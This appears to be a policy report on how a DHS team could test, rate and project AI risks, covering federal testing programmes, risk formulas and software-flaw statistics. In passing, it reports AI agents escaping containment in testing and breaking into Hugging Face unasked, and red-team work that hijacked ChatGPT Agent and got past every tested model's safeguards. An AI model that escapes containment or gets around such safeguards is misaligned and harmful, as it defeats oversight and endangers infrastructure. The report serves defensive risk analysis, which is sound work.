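GAO could only test products already on sale. Under Executive Order 14409, federal agencies can examine a model before its release, though they look for only one kind of danger (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

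The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified benchmark, a standard set of tasks for measuring how well a model can carry out cyber operations. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, in consultation with CISA's director, the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser.

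A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, some of whom the two sides choose together. This staged release is meant to let operators of pipelines or hospitals repair their weak points before everyone else has the model. A draft of the order from May allowed up to 90 days. Trump called off the signing after pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others, and the order that came out in June allowed only 30 (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out any licensing requirement.

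The order also requires CISA to issue directives that speed up the cyber defence of civilian federal agencies, and to help states and infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals and local utilities, get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. CISA also works with the Treasury, the NSA and the National Cyber Director on a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. DHS therefore has a role in the government's most sensitive AI tests, but the order doesn't require anybody to pass the results on to the Secretary's risk analysts.

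Outsiders know little about how the arrangement has worked. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that it ran informally for its first eight weeks, without published criteria or timelines. In that period the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House then met its 1 August deadline for the framework but would not disclose its contents. The White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. In early September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive". Neither the companies nor the government have to release results or say who took part.

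Some secrecy is sensible, since an adversary could train a model on a published benchmark. But De Mooy points out that export controls have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with secret methods of assessment, and that the government could do the same here. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also calls for verifiable evidence rather than trust in institutions. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* doubted that the secrecy was hiding much, because most of the expertise in AI safety is in private companies and the science is still young. If he is right, DHS should not assume that classified results are more reliable.

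The order's scope is a bigger problem for a report on risks to the whole homeland. Neither of GAO's scenarios was a cyberattack, so a model could fall well below the threshold and still do what the four platforms did. The order doesn't require tests of whether models can help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, of persuasion, or of agents that act without instructions, like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. That break-in involved hacking, but a benchmark of hacking skill would show only whether a model could do such a thing, not whether it might do so unasked.

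Many models also fall outside the arrangement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria turn out to be narrow. It also notes that the order provides no new money. Semafor reports that people familiar with the framework told Politico it would cover only American developers' top products and leave out cheaper AI software. An attacker who wanted to avoid a well-guarded model would choose one that the government had not examined.

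### The American and British testing bodies

Two government bodies test models for a wider range of dangers. The American one is CAISI, which is part of NIST. By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI had worked with OpenAI for more than a year on tests of cyber abilities, chemistry and biology, and other national security topics.

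CAISI's best-documented result is from July 2025, when its testers found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on its customer's behalf. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. Then they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on websites. This is a good reason to treat a reassuring test result as provisional. The testers had access to the product and expertise in both computer security and AI, but if they had stopped a little earlier, they would have reported that the flaws were harmless.

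CAISI's latest published test is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the company Scale AI. An honest chemist might ask these questions, but the answers could also help someone make a weapon. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Even when a model recognised that a question could be dangerous, it usually answered. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

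DualChem's written questions measure only what a model knows, although Scale presents the test as a measure of how much a novice gains from AI. Measuring that gain would require comparing how novices do on the same problems with and without the model. Scale has kept the questions private, a practice well worth copying, because developers' models learn the answers to widely available tests, which inflates their scores.

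Apart from work like this, CAISI has published little since officials told it in June to stop publishing its assessments. It has no permanent leader and now reports informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Critics fear that officials could soften its findings to suit the industry, while others hope that being close to the President will bring it more money. It still publishes advice on method, including a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* early in 2026. In October, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents act without instruction during training or testing. One is to confirm that agents are contained before letting them resume work, which OpenAI failed to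 do in July.

CAISI's British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, which belongs to the same technology ministry as the central AI risk team. The Institute receives about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year, and it too relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Its work with OpenAI has concentrated on trying to get past the safeguards against biological misuse so that the company can fix any weaknesses. In December 2025 the Institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although some newer ones had taken its experts far longer. GAO's result the following spring fits that pattern, and the two results are more convincing together because the Institute's testers were specialists, while GAO's were posing as ordinary users.

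A US department can use the Institute's findings, but they cannot replace American ones. The Institute chooses what to test based on British priorities, and it does not publish everything it finds because a full account of a weakness would help attackers.

### What a department should test itself

DHS should borrow other organisations' tests of what models can do rather than try to build its own version of the NSA's benchmark or of CAISI. The risk team has two AI engineers, and developers release new models faster than two people could examine them. The department's own effort is better spent examining the country's defences, which it is in a better position to do than other agencies.

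| What the team needs to know | Best evidence | Where DHS gets it |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Benchmarks and attempts by experts | NSA, CAISI, the UK Institute, developers |
| What it adds | Trials with a comparison group | A research centre under contract to DHS |
| Whether attackers use it | Intelligence and developers' records of misuse | I&A, law enforcement, companies |
| What defences remain | Exercises at real sites | DHS components |

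In a simple exercise, CISA could telephone the control rooms of 60 water utilities, with their managers' agreement, and try to talk the operators out of a password, using an AI imitation of the manager's voice for half of them and an ordinary caller for the rest. This would measure both how much AI helps an attacker and how well the operators resist. The Transportation Security Administration could do something similar with its baggage-scanning software. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for organisations to design their own tests, would be a reasonable starting point. Components may dislike being tested, so the team should agree beforehand to report weaknesses to the Secretary without ranking individual sites.

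Covert tests of chatbots are worth repeating too, since GAO's results were out of date within months. Ten attempts in each of two scenarios on four platforms, at up to 12 hours each, would take up to 960 hours. If each plan took a person two working weeks without AI, a comparison group producing ten plans in each scenario would take another 1,600 hours. The total is about sixteen months of one person's work, which is too much for the team but would be a modest contract for the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center. RAND, which runs that centre, employs several of the researchers who worked with Paskov on uplift trials.

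In between, the team could save money by replaying old prompts on each new model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. A replay shows whether a developer has fixed the weaknesses that testers already found. It will make a new model look safer than it is, because a real attacker whose old prompts failed would write new ones. The register should record a replay as weaker evidence than a fresh attempt. MeriTalk's account of GAO's concessions suggests also recording the date, the model version and the number of attempts with every result.

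The NSA's results are the most urgent of the borrowed results and the hardest to get. CISA's director already has a say when the NSA decides whether a model is a covered frontier model. The director could tell the risk team about each decision on the same day, under the usual rules for classified material, and the team could start checking which utilities and agencies have the weaknesses that the model is good at finding. The team would have at most 30 days before the developer's trusted partners also had the model.

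## Rating the risks that exist now

Test results, incident reports and intelligence each describe one part of a danger. To rate it, the team has to combine them into an estimate of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, given today's AI, today's attackers and today's defences. DHS has usually started from a formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

### The three factors

People used an early version of the formula in the nineteenth century to forecast floods on the Thames, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), a study that Congress requested from the research arm of the US national academies. For a flood, threat is how often the river reaches a given flow, vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails at that flow, and consequence is the damage if it does. When Hurricane Katrina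 struck New Orleans in 2005, water ran over some of the levees. Others collapsed at water levels they should have withstood, because the soil beneath them was weaker than the engineers had assumed, which had led them to underestimate the vulnerability.

For an attack, threat is the number of serious attempts expected in a year, vulnerability is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and consequence is the average loss from a success. For an accident, threat is the frequency of the triggering event, such as a storm unlike any in the training data of a dam's forecasting software.

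Suppose the team wants to rate the risk of AI-assisted break-ins at American water utilities. It doesn't know any of the three factors exactly, so for each it writes down a range that it is 90 percent sure contains the true value. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Factor | Low | High | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat: serious attempts a year | 2 | 10 | Incident reports |
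| Vulnerability: chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 10% | Exercises at utilities |
| Consequence: loss from each success | $5 million | $40 million | Costs of past outages |

Multiplying the three low figures gives an expected loss of $0.2 million a year, and multiplying the three high ones gives $40 million. That range is too wide, because the team is unlikely to have erred in the same direction all three times. A better method uses the ratio of high to low for each factor, which is 5, 5 and 8. If the errors are independent and the true value is as likely to be half the middle estimate as double it, the ratio for the whole product is

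e^√((ln 5)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 8)²) ≈ 22.

The middle estimate is $2.8 million a year, with a 90 percent range from about $0.6 million to $13 million. The expected loss, the average over all the possibilities, is higher, at about $4.4 million, because the possible losses extend much further above the middle estimate than below it.

A 22-fold range is wide, but the National Research Council notes that uncertainty by a factor of 3 to 10, or even more, is common in mature fields such as flood analysis. Its reviewers were more worried by figures that looked too exact. DHS had shown them a method for scoring the security of a whole district, using made-up data for downtown Chicago. The score rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after hypothetical improvements, and DHS presented this as a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability. The reviewers pointed out that if each score was accurate only to within 20 percent,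 the first could be 63 and the second 55, which would reverse the result.

### Attackers who adapt

The reviewers accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sensible way to organise information about risk. They rejected multiplying the three to estimate the risk of terrorism because terrorists react to defences, so a change in one factor changes the others.

Suppose attackers make four attempts a year, two at each of two ports. Each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, and each success costs $20 million, so the expected loss is 4 × 0.1 × $20 million, or $8 million a year. DHS then pays for better defences at the first port, which cut the chance of success there to 2 percent. If the attackers carry on as before, the expected loss falls to

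(2 × 0.02 × $20 million) + (2 × 0.1 × $20 million) = $4.8 million.

But if they notice and make all four attempts at the second port, the loss is still $8 million and DHS has wasted its money. If the attackers who used to target the first port give up altogether, the loss falls to $4 million, less than the formula predicted. AI probably makes attackers switch targets more often, since an attacker whose software can probe hundreds of networks loses little by abandoning one of them.

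The National Research Council recommended that DHS explore methods that allow for this, such as game theory, or Bayesian models that update the probability of an attack as evidence about attackers comes in. In an attacker-defender model, the analyst works out the attackers' best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence for which that response does the least harm. Suppose the same money could cut the chance of success at both ports to 6 percent. Whichever port the attackers chose, the expected loss would be 4 × 0.06 × $20 million, or $4.8 million. That equals the saving calculated with the simple formula, but the attackers can't avoid it by moving.

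In 2010 the reviewers found that none of DHS's methods of risk analysis, except those for natural disasters, was yet adequate to support decisions, because nobody had tested whether the methods gave valid and reliable results. In 2008 an earlier Council panel had told the department not to base decisions on its model of bioterrorism risk until it had corrected the model's flaws. DHS told the 2010 reviewers that it was acting on most of the panel's recommendations, but they thought the changes were too small, because the model still needed more expert estimates than anyone's knowledge of bioterrorism could support.

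Another reply came from FEMA, which used a version of the formula to share out security grants. It set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant because it had neither the staff nor the time to assess each one. For most programmes it weighted threat at 20 percent and consequence at 80 percent. Since population dominated the consequence figure, the formula was close to a headcount. FEMA staff told the reviewers that the organisations receiving the money found this rough method fairly acceptable. That is a reasonable justification for a grant programme, which needs a rule that people can understand and accept. The method would not help an AI risk team, because a rating that ignores vulnerability cannot show whether any defence works.

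A stronger defence of the formula is that it suits rating current risk better than forecasting. The problem with the ports arose when DHS changed the defences, whereas a team rating current risk takes both the defences and the attackers' present habits as given. The team still has to avoid averaging across targets. If one utility's defences fail 2 percent of the time and another's fail 18 percent, the average is 10 percent, but attackers who look for weak targets will mostly face the defences that fail 18 percent of the time. The team should therefore estimate threat and vulnerability together for each kind of target before adding up the results.

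### Coloured grids

Many organisations skip the multiplication and place each risk on a grid, with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Each cell has a colour, and risks in red cells get attention first. A grid is quick to fill in, helps keep a meeting on topic and fits on one slide. The example grid is invented but typical.

| Chance in a year | Under $10 million | $10 million to $100 million | Over $100 million |
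|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Amber | Red | Red |
| 10% to 50% | Green | Amber | Red |
| Under 10% | Green | Green | Amber |

Suppose the team has two risks to place on it. There is a 12 percent chance this year that criminals with cloned voices will divert $12 million in disaster relief, and a 9 percent chance that faulty scheduling software will close a major port at a cost of $95 million. The expected losses are

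0.12 × $12 million = $1.44 million for the fraud, and

0.09 × $95 million = $8.55 million for the port.

The fraud is amber and the port closure is green, so the fraud ranks higher on the grid even though the port closure is about six times as costly. A 49 percent chance of losing $99 million is also amber, although it is about 34 times worse than the fraud.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed the mathematics of such grids and found that these errors are common. A typical grid could correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of risks. Grids did worst when frequent risks tended to be small and rare ones large, and could then do worse than picking at random. A register of AI risks fits that description closely, because it ranges from everyday fraud to biological attack. The fault also appears in official grids. *Problems with Risk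 Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks that a US military safety standard ranks in the wrong order.

Better colouring solves only part of the problem. Cox required only that every red risk be larger than every green one. The invented grid fails this test, since a 55 percent chance of losing $12 million is red, with an expected loss of $6.6 million, while the port closure has a larger expected loss and is green. Cox then proved that if a grid with at least three colours passes the test, every cell in its lowest likelihood row and lowest impact column must be green. The proof also assumes that a tiny change in a risk never turns it straight from green to red, and that risks of equal size get the same colour as far as possible. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proof in plain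 terms. The lowest likelihood row includes events with almost no chance of happening, and their expected loss is almost nothing however terrible they would be.

A biological attack that has a 0.5 percent chance of happening this year and would kill 100,000 people has an expected toll of 500 deaths, but a grid that passes Cox's test shows it in green, next to trivial risks. If the designer colours that corner of the grid amber or red instead, the grid ranks some other risks wrongly. The AI risk team should therefore rank risks by their estimated ranges and, if the Secretary likes colours, use them only to illustrate that ranking.

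The team also should not combine every kind of harm into one number. The National Research Council advised DHS against putting all its risks on a common scale and recommended comparing them side by side. Its reviewers noted that terrorism tends to rank well below natural hazards when only money and deaths are counted, because that count leaves out fear and its effects on society. The register can use the same method for every entry and still show deaths, dollars and days without an essential service in separate columns. The Secretary then has to decide how much to spend to prevent a death, rather than leaving that to a formula.

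### The first federal AI risk assessments

A grid at least requires its author to state a likelihood, which only one of the 17 infrastructure assessments of January 2024 did. GAO reviewed those assessments in GAO-25-107435, published in December 2024. It used federal guidance to identify six activities that a sound assessment should include, checked the list with experts inside and outside GAO, and scored each assessment on each activity.

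| Activity | Result for the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 fully, 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 fully |
| Identify the risks, including threat, vulnerability, likelihood and impact | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | None fully |
| Identify protective measures | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
| Match the measures to the risks | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

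GAO defined the level of risk as a measure combining the probability of an event with the size of the harm. No assessment included such a measure. This partly explains the poor result for matching protective measures to risks, since an agency that doesn't know which of its risks are largest can't easily decide which protective measures matter most. One assessment mentioned several strategies for keeping a network reliable but didn't identify them. DHS counted more than 150 beneficial uses of AI in the same documents.

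The agencies blamed the short deadline and the lack of data, but the scores suggest that DHS's template was the main cause. Most agencies had followed it, and it did not cover estimating likelihood, evaluating the level of risk or matching measures to risks. They did nearly everything it covered, including listing uses and protective measures, and did badly on what it left out. A shortage of data would have justified a wide range, but it does not explain why 16 of the 17 assessments gave no estimate of likelihood.

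DHS first promised GAO that it would fix the guidance by 31 March 2025. That month President Trump ordered a review of federal preparedness policy, and DHS paused work under the 2024 security memorandum on infrastructure. DHS told GAO that it had not finished because of the pause, and moved its target to March 2027. By then there may be no assessments for the guidance to improve, because the order that required them is no longer in force. The AI risk team could still use a finished template for its own entries on infrastructure.

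### Software flaws as an indicator

The AI risk team would have more numbers on cyber risk than on any other risk, and they are easy to misread. When someone finds a flaw in software, an authorised organisation can give it a public number, called a CVE. AI has made flaws much easier to find. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by 13 November. Another counter, CVE.ICU, put the total at 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

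VulnCheck also records which flaws attackers have used. Cornelißen and other reporters wrote in November that the share was steady at about 1.4 percent. Because the total number of flaws doubled, a steady share would still mean twice as many exploited flaws to defend against, up from about 670 in 2025 to about 1,360 in 2026.

The 2026 figure is right, since VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones by mid-November, but the 2025 figure is wrong. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives 884 for that year, so the number exploited has risen by 54 percent with six weeks of 2026 still to come. At the average pace of 2026 so far, the total for the year would be about 1,570, nearly 80 percent more than in 2025. The 884 flaws were about 1.8 percent of those recorded in 2025. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) shows that this share has been falling since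 it peaked at 2.7 percent in late 2023.

Other counts support a rise of about that size. CISA's much shorter list of exploited flaws had 324 additions by 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) puts the rise in exploits at 70 percent.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
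| Flaws recorded (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November | 103% |
| Flaws exploited (VulnCheck) | 884 | 1,363 by mid-November | 54% |
| Flaws exploited (CISA's list) | 224 | 324 by 27 November | 45% |

The share is a poor indicator of danger because both of its counts can change for unrelated reasons. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, does not calculate it because more organisations may now issue CVE numbers, which alone raises the total. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reported in June that some of the increase came from organisations adding old flaws to the records. The number of recorded flaws can also rise because defenders are finding more of them. Google found 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in one update to its Chrome browser, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in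 tech sector, shows database* (2026).

The number of flaws exploited is a better measure, but a team that checked it only once could still have been misled. In July, Business Standard found no increase on CISA's list, and a threat analyst at the security company Trend Micro said the numbers did not support the "doom and gloom prophets". He was right at the time, but the rate later rose. VulnCheck listed 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, fewer than three a day, and 868 in the next four and a half months, more than six a day. Closer monitoring may explain some of the increase, but attackers also seem to be getting faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, and Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) reports that it has fallen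 further since the summer.

None of these figures shows how much of the rise comes from attackers' use of AI. Garrity traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for other flaws. This suggests that the flaws AI finds are no more dangerous than the rest, but it doesn't show whether attackers used AI to exploit either kind. The team should add the count of exploited flaws to its entry on AI-assisted break-ins as a sign of the level of attacks, and look in developers' records of misuse for the part AI plays.

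CISA's list also has gaps. OpenEMR is a free medical records system that an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use. In November, after publishing many flaws in it, VulnCheck set up decoy copies, and attackers arrived within a day. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days using eight flaws, none of which was on CISA's list. VulnCheck sells information about exploited flaws, so it gains when people doubt the government's list, but anyone can check whether a flaw is on it.

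The gaps matter because CISA now uses the list to rate risks. Its directive of June 2026 requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them put off the others (announced in CISA, 2026). For each flaw, an agency asks whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether the attacker would gain partial or full control. In the worst case, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in. The method is good for this narrow purpose because it produces a deadline from answers an engineer can look up, so nobody has to guess a probability. But a hospital that borrowed it in November would have found that the OpenEMR flaws were not on the list, although attackers were already using them.

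### When the evidence is thin

Most entries on the register will have far less evidence to support them than software flaws do. The sample entry on AI agents that break into systems without being told to gave a 2 percent chance that one would cut off an essential service before 2028, and that single figure makes the team look better informed than it is.

A rough calculation shows how little the record alone can establish. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and no public account describes one reaching an infrastructure operator. Suppose there were exactly 80 such escapes and that they were independent. At 95 percent confidence, the chance that an escape leads to a break-in at an operator could still be as high as

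1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 0.037,

or 3.7 percent. If another 80 agents escaped before 2028, a rate that high would make at least one such break-in 95 percent likely. The counts are therefore compatible with almost no risk and with near certainty.

Analysts can narrow that range only by judgement. Most break-ins would not interrupt a service for a full day, many operators can run their equipment by hand, and developers have received new advice on containing their agents, so the team might settle on 0.5 to 8 percent. The entry should state which part comes from counting and which from judgement, so that a reader who disagrees about the operators' manual controls can see what to change. If experts disagree, the range should include all their estimates, and the entry should explain why they disagree. The National Research Council asked DHS to document dissenting views and to track over time whether its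 experts' assumptions proved correct.

The rating also needs a statement of confidence, which describes the quality of the evidence, not the size of the risk. The team could define the confidence levels like this.

| Confidence | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| High | Counts or repeated tests from at least two independent sources that agree |
| Moderate | One good set of data, or several separate cases that point the same way |
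| Low | A single case, or expert judgement alone |

The same evidence can justify different levels of confidence in different claims. GAO's covert tests of chatbots and the British institute's results justify high confidence that a determined user can get past the safeguards, but only low confidence about how often that happens. The team should also keep confidence out of the risk ranking, because a busy official can easily read "low confidence" as "low risk" when it may mean that nobody has studied the risk.

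Finally, each entry should name the evidence that would narrow its range most. For the water utilities, that is evidence about the cost of an outage, where the high estimate was eight times the low one. If records of past outages cut that ratio to two, the range for the whole risk would shrink from 22-fold to about 11-fold. Testing the utilities' defences would be less useful. If CISA's engineers tried to break into 60 of them and succeeded at three, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 1 to 14 percent, which is wider than the range the team started with. Narrowing it to between 3 and 7 percent would take about 600 tests, with 30 successes.

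Estimates of consequences are the easiest to check against what happened. But the National Research Council found that when modellers working for DHS projected the economic damage from Hurricane Ike around Houston, nobody compared the projection with the real losses. The modellers explained that the storm had taken a different path from the one in the model. The reviewers replied that the modellers could have rerun the model with the actual path.

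Sometimes the range is already narrow enough to make a decision. Suppose a training programme would cost $200,000 a year and halve the chance that a break-in at a water utility succeeds. It would save $300,000 a year at the low end of the range and $6.5 million at the high end, so it would pay for itself either way unless the attackers moved on to other targets. The team would then do better to find out whether attackers would move on than to narrow the range further.

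## Projecting future risks

By the time DHS spends money on a risk, the rating that justified the spending is out of date. A programme planned in 2027 for the fiscal 2029 budget can start in October 2028 at the earliest, so the risk team has to estimate how serious the risk will be by then. It has four main methods.

| Method | Inputs | Steps | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend | Past measurements | Fit a rate, check that it has been steady, carry it forward | A value at a future date | The series measures the wrong thing, or the trend breaks |
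| Watching indicators | A measurable quantity and a threshold | Fix the threshold in advance, measure on a schedule, compare | A warning that a danger is closer | The number moves for reasons unrelated to the danger |
| Writing scenarios | The main uncertainties | Combine them into a few different futures, try each plan in all of them | Plans that hold up in several futures | Readers mistake a vivid story for a forecast |
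| Expert elicitation | A precise question, evidence and a panel | Private estimates, discussion, revised estimates, combination | A probability and a spread | The experts share a blind spot |

### Extending a trend

Price is a sensible series to start with, because a dangerous tool reaches more people as it gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated for the research group Epoch AI the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. The price of a given score fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Over 18 months that comes to

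13^1.5 ≈ 47,

so a job that costs $47 today would cost about $1 in June 2028.

To turn this into a projection, the team needs a price at which the danger would change. Suppose a criminal group can now pay $10,000 in usage fees for AI agents to break into a utility's network, and the team thinks many more groups would try it at $100. (Both figures are invented.) At Epoch's average rate, the hundredfold fall takes

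ln 100 / ln 13 ≈ 1.8 years,

which means September 2028, a few weeks before the new programme could start.

Projecting from a single science exam gives a much earlier date. In January 2025 a model could answer 75 percent of a set of PhD-level questions correctly for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, another did so for 0.04 cents. Roodman and Bye put the fall at 725-fold (the rounded prices give 750-fold), about 15 times the average fall over the same length of time. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured a slower rate in *The Price of Progress*, finding that prices for a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

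| Series | Fall per year | Price of the $10,000 job after 18 months | When it reaches $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science exam | About 80-fold | $14 | December 2027 |
| Epoch, score only just reached | 75-fold, slowing to 4.7-fold over two years | $73 | April 2028 |
| Epoch, average | 13-fold | $210 | September 2028 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, fast end | 10-fold | $320 | December 2028 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, slow end | 5-fold | $890 | October 2029 |
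| Epoch, score reached two years ago | 4.7-fold | $980 | November 2029 |

The dates are almost two years apart, although every row comes from careful measurement. The science exam is a poor guide because it is one score on one test, and the starting price was for a model that had just come out. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, so the team first has to ask when AI became able to do the job. April 2028 is the better guess if agents learned to break into such networks last month, and late 2029 is better if they have been able to do it for two years.

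Gundlach and colleagues also found that running the best models costs 3 to 18 times more each year, because the models are larger and do more reasoning before they answer. At that rate, work that costs $10,000 with today's best model would cost between $52,000 and $760,000 with the best model of mid-2028. The falling price of older abilities matters for most crime, because a fraud gang can wait for it to drop. A foreign intelligence service that wants the newest abilities has to pay the rising price, which for now limits how many governments and groups can have them.

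Neither price covers everything an attacker needs. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article objected that finished work also requires retries, checking and human approval, and expected its price to fall much more slowly. That is probably right for businesses, but criminals can tolerate more failures, so the gap should be smaller for crime.

Company safeguards are another obstacle, but only until models outside the companies' control have the same ability. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer's graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. That lag may be growing, though. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the lead of the best closed model over the best open one at 3.3 percent in March 2026, up from 0.5 percent in August 2024.

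Trends can also change pace. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the highest score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length. Models without that training have improved by 6 points a year. A projection at that slower rate would have been 16 points too low after two years. The tests can be faulty too. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used benchmarks, from 2 percent of one mathematics test to 42 percent of another.

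### Watching indicators

An indicator is useful when a data series is too short to extrapolate from, as long as the team decides beforehand what level would be worrying. One much-discussed candidate is OpenAI's estimate of the share of research tasks its AI agents finish without help. The November edition of *Research acceleration* (2026) gives 23 percent in March and 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

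These numbers bear on the homeland only indirectly, because they don't measure what attackers do. If agents do more of the research, OpenAI may improve its models faster, dangerous abilities may arrive sooner, and utilities and agencies would have less time to prepare. Experts disagree about how much AI-assisted research has already sped up progress. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's internal index of model ability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably explained most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that higher spending explains much of it.

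According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may now hand over different tasks, which would account for part of the rise. The effect could be large, because agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, an increase in monitoring from 10 to 40 percent of the total would raise the overall success rate from 30 to 47 percent, even if the agents got no better at either.

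Success is also loosely defined. In the September edition, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), software judged whether each task succeeded, and the results excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

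The team could still use the measure to decide when to check its dates. For example, it could decide now to review every projection that relies on a trend in price or ability if the unaided success rate for tasks of four to eight hours passes 50 percent. At the pace of March to October, the rate would pass 50 percent around March 2027. Before relying on the threshold, the team should ask OpenAI for the results by type of task, so that a change in the mix of tasks doesn't trigger the review.

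OpenAI's own thresholds for cyber ability are closer to the danger DHS cares about. On 7 August, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have "critical" cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but increased use on other models offset about 85 percent of that drop. The restriction slowed work on one model but hardly reduced total training, so a DHS analyst should not take such a restriction as a sign that progress has paused.

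An indicator can also stay flat while a danger grows. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came mainly from later stages of training, so a team that watched only perplexity would have missed nearly all of it.

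### Writing scenarios

A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future. To write several, the team picks the uncertainties that would change its plans most. It might pick whether dangerous AI abilities stay inside products that companies monitor, and whether utilities repair software flaws faster than attackers find them. Two answers to each question give four futures. A plan that relies on developers reporting misuse would fail in the two futures where anyone can run a dangerous model at home. Manual controls at water utilities would help in all four, and the team can learn this without knowing how likely each future is.

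Each detail that makes a scenario more convincing also makes it less likely. If a story depends on five developments that are independent of one another and each 70 percent likely, the chance that all five happen is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

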